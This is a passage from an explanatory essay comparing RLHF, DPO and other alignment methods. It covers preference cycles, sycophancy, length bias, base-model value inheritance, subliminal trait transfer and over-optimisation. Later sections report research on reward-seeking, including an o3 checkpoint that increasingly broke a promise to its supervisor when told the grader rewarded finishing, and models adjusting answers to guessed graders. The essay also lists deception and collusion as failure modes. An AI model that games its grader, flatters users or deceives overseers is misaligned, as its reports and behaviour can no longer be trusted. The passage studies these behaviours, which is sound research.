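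Nobody can compute Z in practice, since a language model has far too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it by solving for the score instead:

r(y) = β log[ π\*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry formula only uses the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. If w is the answer the judge preferred and l is the one the judge rejected, the gap is

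β log[ π\*(w) / π₀(w) ] − β log[ π\*(l) / π₀(l) ].

DPO replaces π\* with the model being trained, and its loss for the pair is −log σ(gap). It does not fit a reward network, but each answer still has an implicit reward, β log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ].

When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Later, with β at 0.1, the log-ratio might be 2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one.

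| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of the preferred answer | 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected answer | 0.1 × (−1) | −0.1 |
| Gap | 0.2 − (−0.1) | 0.3 |
| Modelled preference | σ(0.3) | 0.574 |
| Loss | −log σ(0.3) | 0.554 |

The odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one are now exp(3), or about 20, times what they were in the frozen copy. Yet this implies only a 57% chance that a judge would pick the preferred answer. If judges pick such answers more often than that, training will keep raising these odds.

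The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is a fair description. They prove that, under mild conditions, implicit rewards can represent any set of scores that the Bradley–Terry formula allows, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect training. Researchers have also used DPO-trained models directly as reward models. In *RewardBench* (2024), a set of tests for reward models, these models did clearly worse without the frozen copy, as one would expect from the formula.

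DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the assumptions and goal of reward modelling. It still assumes that judges' choices depend on one score per answer, and it still aims to maximise that score minus a penalty for drift from the reference model. DPO and training with a separate reward model share an optimum only with unlimited data and perfect training. In practice they can go wrong at different points, and over-optimisation, for example, takes a different form when there is no separate reward model to exploit.

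### One score for everyone

A single score per answer cannot represent every pattern of preferences, even when each person is consistent. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the people whose preferences matter fall into three equal groups.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | A | B | C |
| Second third | B | C | A |
| Last third | C | A | B |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward model that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

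*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no two answers are exactly tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

Training still produces scores for a preference cycle, but they are uninformative. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score, so the model predicts an even split where two-thirds of people agree. RLHF would then not favour any of the three. DPO's implicit rewards would also be equal, which means equal log-ratios between the trained model and the frozen copy. The three answers would therefore keep their original relative probabilities, and adding DPO as a backup for RLHF would not help.

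It is hard to say how often this happens. For three answers, Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings and found that about 6% gave a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100%. That result assumes people draw their rankings at random, although some answers may be more popular than others. Real raters presumably agree more about whether a sum is right than about which poem is best, so cycles are probably a bigger problem for questions of taste and politics than for questions of fact.

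Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, avoids the problem by keeping the comparisons but dropping the single score. A network directly estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, and two language models then compete to write the preferred answer. In the example above, the stable outcome is to give A, B and C a third of the probability each. Rubric graders, by contrast, can work without comparisons but still reduce each answer to one number. The label "descended from RLHF" is too coarse to predict which of these methods will have trouble with a cycle.

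### Biases in the preference data

Later methods inherit assumptions through formulas, but they also inherit some faults from the human judgements themselves. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in existing human preference data and found that judges are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

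Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias of this kind can grow. Suppose a user states a false belief, 30% of the starting model's answers agree with it, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.05 higher than every answer that corrects the user. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 41%. A smaller β would raise it further. If the starting model never agreed with the false belief, the share would stay at zero.

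Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or a challenge to the right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap drives the change in sycophancy.

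The mechanism can operate without a separate reward model. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so training with it on the same biased comparisons should produce the same tilt. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI judges might avoid human raters' biases. It might, but in the original RLAIF method people's judgements had already shaped the AI judge, so replacing the raters removes only one route for the bias.

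The other well-known bias is towards long answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that score correlated strongly with length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) then showed that DPO exploits length too.

The effect of length on DPO's measured gains varies by model. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares two measures of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, one of which corrects for length. DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.73 points on the uncorrected measure and 3.20 on the corrected one. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.33 and 6.96. Length accounts for only about a third of the apparent gain in the smaller model and a sixth in the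 larger one.

DPO may have inherited only part of its length bias from its data, and the rest may come from the method itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the original preference data, but substantially on answers that the trained model writes. The implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, so it is tied to length in a way that a separate reward model's score is not.

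Designers have known about length bias for years, and it has changed more than sycophancy has. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on maths questions with short and long versions of the correct answer. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

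All five models were still sycophantic. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could get right on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. They could reduce length bias by removing one direction from a model's internal activity, but the same treatment for sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right. This fits the earlier suggestion that known weaknesses disappear from a lineage faster than unnoticed ones, though some known weaknesses are hard to remove.

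Later methods can also reuse preference data from earlier ones. UltraFeedback is a collection of prompts and AI-written answers from 2023. For its experiments, *MatrixReward* (2026) gave an AI model 2,560 of these prompts, each with its four stored answers, and had it write three to five rubrics per prompt. The model being trained and the judge were different by then, but the rubrics still reflected what models were writing in 2023.

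Other rubric methods depend on old judgements to different degrees. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that several teams extract their rubrics from pairwise comparisons. The system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) writes its rubric from the instruction alone and uses preference labels only to select training examples whose scores agree with the labels. This dependence is much weaker, but it could still pass on a bias. If the judges who produced the labels liked flattery, the selection would throw out examples in which the rubric had penalised it.

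A grader's lineage can matter even if it uses no preference labels, because it can inherit errors from the models it learns from. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models score the same answers, then trains its grader on the median score for each criterion. The median removes an error that only one model makes but keeps an error that most of them share. A feature table with one row for "uses a rubric" would treat all rubric-based systems as alike, though they differ a good deal in what they could have inherited.

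### What reward models inherit from their base

Because a reward model now usually starts as a copy of a language model, it has an ancestor that no account of its training method would mention. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked whether this ancestor affects what a reward model likes. (Brian Christian is not the Paul Christiano of the 2017 paper.)

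The study tested ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Each reward model ranked possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then used a dictionary from psychology to sort the answers into agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which are about individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which are about relationships.

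Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

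The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so this comparison alone couldn't show that the base model was responsible. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models give to these words, both after instruction training and after pretraining alone.

Christian and colleagues also borrowed DPO's implicit reward, in which the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as a reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted this log ratio by how likely the models were to use each word, so that strings neither model would write did not dominate. They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, and in every pair the weighted score leaned further towards Llama for "Freedom" than for "Love".

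The strongest evidence comes from two reward models trained for the study with identical preference data and settings. One started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the other from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed.

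In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the number of preferences grew, though it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. The source of the data made little difference. A third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen family, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the other two did not close even after 100,000 preferences.

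A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 preferences. But that group's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's language ability, and it may have preserved the model's preferences too. The 100,000 figure is therefore best read as a result for one pair of small base models and two groups of words, not as a general threshold.

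The findings are also limited because the tests mostly used one-word answers, and the researchers measured the reward models' scores without training language models on them to see which preferences would transfer. Nor is a preference for "freedom" over "love" a safety failure. But the controlled runs do establish that two reward models can have the same method, data and settings and still differ because of the weights they started from.

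### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning at first seemed an even clearer sign of shared weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model with a preference for some animal could pass that preference to another model through data that had nothing to do with animals. The first model, the teacher, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the animal and trained the second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal, but only if it shared a base model with the teacher.

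Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student for one step to imitate the teacher on any data also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) later confirmed the effect, reporting it on eight new tasks.

The restriction to a shared base has not held up. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models that differ in known ways, such as their initial random weights or the order of their pretraining data. They trained many students on numbers from a teacher biased towards an animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the number of students that favoured the animal more than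 every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among them. Every row except the last is for the Pythia family.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
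| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect here is much stronger with shared weights, but some transfer occurs without them. In the Pythia models, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues created new sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies, and these kept 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

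In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. Shared weights aren't sufficient either, since *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that one model, Ministral, did not show the effect.

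A developer therefore can't rule out a hidden trait by choosing a student from a different family. The trait passes through data, and shared weights often make the student more likely to acquire it. None of these experiments trained on preference judgements, so they don't show whether an AI judge passes its traits to the model it helps to train. This is worth testing for RLAIF, where the judge and the model in training can share a base.

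### Descent of ideas and descent of weights

An alignment method's lineage and a model's lineage can vary independently. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLHF share a method but no weights. When RLHF and representation engineering are applied to the same Llama model, the results share weights, though the two methods come from different lines of research. A developer who wants to know whether two safeguards are related has to check both lineages.

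Descent through weights and descent between methods need separate evidence. Christian and colleagues held the method constant and changed the base model, so their results show that weights matter, but not that RLHF and DPO share faults because one was derived from the other. To test the second claim, researchers would have to hold the base model and the data constant and change the method.

Two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested start from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models but come from different developers. They favoured responses that agreed with mistaken users 31% and 58% of the time. The first developer also put an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through the same training pipeline, and its rate was 24%. Changing the developer therefore shifted the rate by about 27 points, while changing the base shifted it by 7. Three models are weak evidence, but they suggest that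 sycophancy depends more on the data and training than on the base. In the controlled runs, by contrast, the preference for "freedom" or "love" came from the base.

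## When the same failure has different causes

Two reward models can be trained with the same method, data and settings and still score answers differently because they started from different weights. Someone who classifies by features can add the starting weights to each model's description. Someone who classifies by lineage would reply that any description will still leave something out. They disagree about whether a developer can learn anything from a method's ancestry that isn't in a description of the method.

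### What ancestry can add

Let X be a complete description of a method, including its formulas, code, data and starting weights, and let L be its lineage. The feature view holds that

P(failure given X and L) = P(failure given X).

In other words, learning L doesn't improve a prediction for someone who already knows X. Statisticians say X screens off L. Similarly, a falling barometer helps predict a storm, but not for someone who already knows the air pressure.

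The lineage view can accept this equation, because its objection is that nobody ever has X. Split X into K, the part that researchers have recorded, and U, everything else. Then

P(failure given K and L) = sum over every possible U of P(failure given K and U) × P(U given K and L).

Lineage appears only in the last factor. It improves the prediction if it is evidence about parts of the method that the feature table doesn't record, and those parts affect whether the method fails. If designers copied only what was in the table, lineage would not improve the prediction.

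Lineage can matter for joint failures even when it makes no difference to the risk of either method alone. Suppose two methods descend from a third, which has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that nobody has listed. A method with the flaw fails 50% of the time and a method without it fails 10% of the time, so each has a 30% chance of failing. If both copied the part in question, either both have the flaw or neither does. Assuming nothing else links their failures, the chance that both fail is

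0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13.

If the two methods had separate origins, each with its own 50% chance of the flaw, the chance that both fail would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. But if someone inspects both methods and finds the flaw in each, the chance that both fail is 0.25 regardless of their lineage, as the feature view implies.

So the dispute is about how much goes unrecorded and how often designers copy it, which will vary by failure. Over-optimisation is a good test case because researchers first studied it in RLHF and blamed the reward model, then found it in methods that have no separate reward model.

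### Over-optimisation in RLHF

Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality caused by training too far against an imperfect measure of it. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. The quality of the answers at first rises with the score, then falls as the score keeps rising.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the first extensive measurements in 2023. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a more powerful reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They found that the gold score followed a simple curve,

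R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where R is the gain over the starting model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far training has moved the model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. With a at 1.5 and b at 0.5, for example, the curve gives these values:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
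| 2 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.48 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 3.69 |
| 12 | 144 | 3.09 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.82 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is 7.4 here. Whatever the constants, it falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times that value.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct alignment algorithms such as DPO also suffer from overoptimization, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Two of the researchers had helped to design DPO.

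They first wrote three of these algorithms as one formula. For each pair of answers, let x be the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, which is the gap DPO's loss uses. Each algorithm minimises the average of a function g(x) over the preference data, and the algorithms differ only in g.

| Algorithm | g(x) | Loss at x = 0 | Loss at x = 1 | Loss at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
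| DPO | −log σ(x) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so there is always some pressure to widen it further. SLiC's loss stops creating that pressure when the gap reaches 1. IPO's loss rises when the gap exceeds 1, so training narrows it.

Rafailov and colleagues used each algorithm to train Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β, because a smaller β lets the model drift further. They measured quality as the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

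With all three algorithms, the summaries improved and then got worse as the models moved away from their starting point. At the largest size, most runs with a weak penalty on drift did best after only a quarter of the data and then deteriorated. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so this was not the usual problem of training too long on the same examples.

Model size made a large difference. The smallest models drifted furthest and started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest were less prone to over-optimisation, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. IPO's designers had predicted that its loss would control drift better than DPO's, and for a given β it generally did. A developer who knew only that IPO belonged to the same family as DPO would not have expected this, but one who looked at the shape of its loss might have.

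The curve from RLHF also fitted the new results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the RLHF curve. Many processes improve something for a while and then damage it, so the same rise and fall in both sets of results is weak evidence that the failures have the same cause.

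Rafailov and colleagues were cautious about this themselves, and wrote that the "underlying causes may be distinct".

### Two routes to an unseen answer

Over-optimisation in RLHF has two common explanations. One is that the reward model has learned to treat a feature such as length as a sign of quality. DPO can pick up the same problem from the preference data. The other is that reinforcement learning leads the language model to write answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If the reward model scores some bad ones too highly, training makes them more common.

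*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for the second explanation. The researchers took the answers that a language model wrote during RLHF and separated out those containing a word choice that the reward model's training data did not support. They compared each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model about which was better 75.91% of the time for supported answers but only 58.10% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers also grew during training, so the reward model became less reliable as training went on.

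DPO can't go wrong in exactly this way, because it doesn't use a reward model to score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues traced DPO's problem to a loss with too few constraints, and gave an example with one prompt and three possible answers.

Call the answers A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons that contradict each other: one judge preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. Nobody judged C. If x is the gap in implicit reward between A and B, the total DPO loss is

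−log σ(x) − log σ(−x).

This is smallest when x is zero, which means that training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the starting model gives all three answers equal probability, A and B must stay equally likely, but the loss does not constrain the probability of C. The table sets β to 1.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
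| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.50 |

A model that almost always gives the answer nobody judged does as well as one that never gives it. Rafailov and colleagues count putting all the probability on C as a minimum too. (Strictly, x is undefined there because it involves the logarithm of zero, but a model can get as close to that point as it likes without raising the loss.)

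The example shows only that the loss allows this outcome. Training might not produce it, and a model that started with equal probabilities would not change, since its loss is already as low as possible. So the researchers also ran a small simulation in which a network chose among three actions at each step. They trained it to imitate one sequence of actions, then applied each algorithm to a single comparison between that sequence and another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial amount of probability to sequences outside the comparison.

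RLHF can also end up favouring C. The reward model would give A and B equal scores, and its score for C would depend on how the network generalised. If it mistakenly scored C 3 points above the others, the ideal solution with β = 1 would multiply C's odds against each of them by exp(3), or about 20, and C would get 91% of the probability. If it correctly scored C 3 points below the others, C would get only about 2%. The damage in RLHF therefore comes from a false score for C, whereas DPO's loss has no term for C.

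Whether this counts as one failure or two depends on how specifically the failure is described. The two methods share a weakness, since preference data leave most possible answers unjudged, and DPO inherited its reliance on such data from RLHF. But the missing judgements lead to bad answers through a different mechanism in each method. Biologists face the same issue with the wings of birds and bats, which are homologous as forelimbs but evolved independently as wings.

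This supports the lineage view, but less than the matching curves suggest. Someone who knew that DPO came from RLHF would have been right to check it for over-optimisation, but could easily have been wrong about the mechanism and therefore the fix. Someone using a feature table with a row for "has a separate reward model" would have wrongly concluded that DPO was safe, because it doesn't have one, while a row for "learns from a limited set of comparisons" would have led them to expect the problem.

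### Reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, a more recent failure, may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from reward modelling. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is different from cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests, which it may do out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward.

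Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader acts just like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

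The documents had to contrast the grader's taste with somebody else's. If they had described only the grader's, a model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing and changed its style to please them.

The team tested checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. Gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law stayed fairly flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The table shows how often the model broke a promise to its supervisor in another experiment, where it could not finish the task without doing so.

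| Checkpoint | When documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | When documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints came from the same run and base model, so ancestry alone can't explain why the gap grew. Something about further training increased it.

Højmark and colleagues list signs of similar behaviour in models from other developers. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to match. But other runs may differ. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This was a small course project, but it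 counts against the idea that any method descended from reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking.

### Why a trait spreads during training

An equation from evolutionary biology helps explain why runs might differ. George Price published it in 1970 as a way to track a population's average for some trait across generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. Give every possible answer a score for some trait, such as flattery, and let T be the model's average score. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, then

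change in T = covariance of ω and the trait score.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 40% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones are flattering, so 30% of all answers are flattering. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every incorrect answer by 0.8. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%, or 32%, although the training step rewarded only correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

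A trait that appears in no answer can't spread this way, because every answer has the same score for it and the covariance is zero. In a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and answer, the equation reproduced the rise and fall of traits. It also closely matched a trait's changes in a small language model trained on arithmetic problems in which users suggested answers. The trait was how easily a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

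For training to reinforce a trait, the trait must be present at the start and correlate with reward. Whether it is present depends on the model's initial weights, and therefore on its ancestry. Whether it correlates with reward depends on the tasks and the grader. Two runs could have the same training pressure and still end differently because one model rarely thought about graders before training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this dependence on the starting model, including a rich-get-richer effect.

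The range of tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at the start. As a made-up example, suppose each task has its own narrow trick that earns full reward, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants, earns full reward on every task. Each round of training doubles the weight of the strategies that succeed in it. Reward-seeking starts at a thousandth of the weight of each trick, but it doubles every round, while each trick doubles only in rounds that use its task.

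| Number of tasks sharing 20 rounds | Doublings of each narrow trick | Doublings of reward-seeking | Final weight of reward-seeking relative to each trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | about 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | about 33 |

The total amount of training is the same in each row, but every round reinforces reward-seeking, while a narrow trick is reinforced only by training on its own task. Real training is much messier, and for some tasks no general strategy will work as well as the narrow one. If the pattern holds, though, a narrower or shorter training run could explain the result for Olmo.

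Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a way to go beyond toy models. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team has checked it across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could show whether the same pressure increased reward-seeking in two models.

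On current evidence, reward-seeking seems to be partly inherited and partly developed afresh in each training run. RLHF, RLAIF and rubric graders all inherited from reinforcement learning the practice of training a model to raise a grader's score. The model's habit of thinking about the grader appears to develop again in each run, from whatever tendency the base model had. Sticklebacks, which are small sea fish, lost most of their armour plates in a similar way. Many populations moved into separate freshwater lakes and lost their plates independently, usually because selection favoured an inherited gene variant that was already present but rare in the sea. Biologists call this parallel evolution.

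DPO would be a useful comparison because it dropped reinforcement learning. Researchers could train one copy of a model with RLHF and another with DPO on the same judgements, then measure the grader gap in both. Reinforcement learning isn't strictly necessary to make a model follow its grader, since Højmark and colleagues did it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. But they did it deliberately, to check that their measurement could detect a grader-pleasing model. DPO might never produce one by accident.

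### Trying a repair on a relative

Paracetamol lowers a fever whether the patient has flu or malaria, so a lower temperature afterwards doesn't help the doctor tell them apart. A drug that kills malaria parasites is more informative because it does nothing for flu. Researchers can test alignment methods in the same way. If a repair aimed at one part of RLHF stops a failure, they can try the same repair in DPO. If it works there too, the two methods probably fail for the same reason; otherwise, the reasons probably differ.

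Two methods that fail for the same reason can have acquired the flaw separately. The later method inherited the flaw only if it also copied the repaired part from the earlier one, which the designers' papers and code can usually show.

The three-answer example shows how much depends on the choice of repair.

| Repair | Effect in DPO | Effect in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a comparison in which a judge prefers A to C | lowers C | lowers C |
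| Penalise answers that are not in the data | lowers C | lowers C |
| Correct the reward model's score for C | no such score exists | lowers C |
| Add a loss for imitating A and B | removes solutions that favour C | works against the false score but leaves it in place |

The repairs in the top two rows address the missing judgements themselves, so they work in both methods and point to the weakness that DPO inherited. The other two address how each method handles missing judgements, which is where the methods differ. A researcher who tried only one of the four repairs could conclude either that the failure was inherited or that it wasn't, depending on the repair.

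Real repairs are harder to interpret. A stronger penalty on drift reduces over-optimisation in both RLHF and DPO, but it limits every kind of change, so its success in both is weak evidence that they share a cause. Dai and colleagues' repair for RLHF is more specific. During reinforcement learning, it assigns the lowest possible value to word choices that the reward model's data do not support and leaves other values unchanged. It prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tried. DPO has no such values to adjust, so researchers would have to adapt the repair, perhaps by penalising unsupported word choices directly. If the adapted version failed, they wouldn't know whether DPO's over-optimisation has a different cause or the adaptation was bad.

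A common repair in DPO is to add the imitation loss from the last row of the table, which stops the probability of preferred answers from falling during training. Developers used it for Llama 3.1. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC. They found that making preferred answers more probable did not reliably improve the models' output and sometimes made it worse. A slightly lower probability tended to give more varied answers and better results on new prompts. The repair can therefore be too strong, and if one attempt to use it in a related method fails, the strength might be the only problem.

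A repair can also rule out a suspected cause within one method. DPO exploits the preference for long answers in its data, so length might have explained its over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction for DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The summaries still got worse as the model drifted further, so it had evidently learned to exploit something besides length. The correction may even have aggravated the problem.

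For reward-seeking, the obvious method to test is inoculation prompting. Developers tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the exploit as defying its instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this helps partially but can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Researchers could try it on several base models under the same training, and on one base model under different kinds of training. If its success depended mostly on the base model, that would suggest that models inherit reward-seeking through their weights. If it depended mostly on the training, pressure from the grader would be the more likely source.

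A reward-seeking model will stop cheating once it learns that graders now penalise cheating, so the repair will appear to have worked even if the model still seeks reward. The grader gap is a safer measure of success than good behaviour, because it shows whether the model would change its behaviour again if it came to believe that the grader wanted something else.

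## How well each classification predicts shared failures

Even a small shared weakness can undo most of the protection from having several safeguards. In the earlier example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all ten. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.001, even if the other 99% of failures are independent. That is ten million times the chance for fully independent safeguards.

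A classification is therefore most useful if it helps identify shared causes of failure, including rare ones. Evidence of how well features and lineage do this comes from expert judgements about when particular alignment methods would fail, and from measurements of programs and language models. These are not alignment methods, but they fail often enough for researchers to count the failures.

### Seven methods under seven conditions

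The most direct evidence about alignment methods is the analysis that Dung and Mai circulated in October 2025 and published in July 2026. They separate general failure modes, which can affect methods of very different designs, from specific ones that affect only a narrow technical family. Debate has a specific failure mode, for example, if truths turn out to be no easier to argue for than falsehoods. They studied seven general ones:

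- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, which is mostly lost performance.
- **Capability growth:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate with each other to defeat the safeguard.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, such as training on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
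- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Dangerous generalisation:** what a model learned in alignment training carries over badly to new situations.

The table gives their verdicts. "Fails" means that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition.

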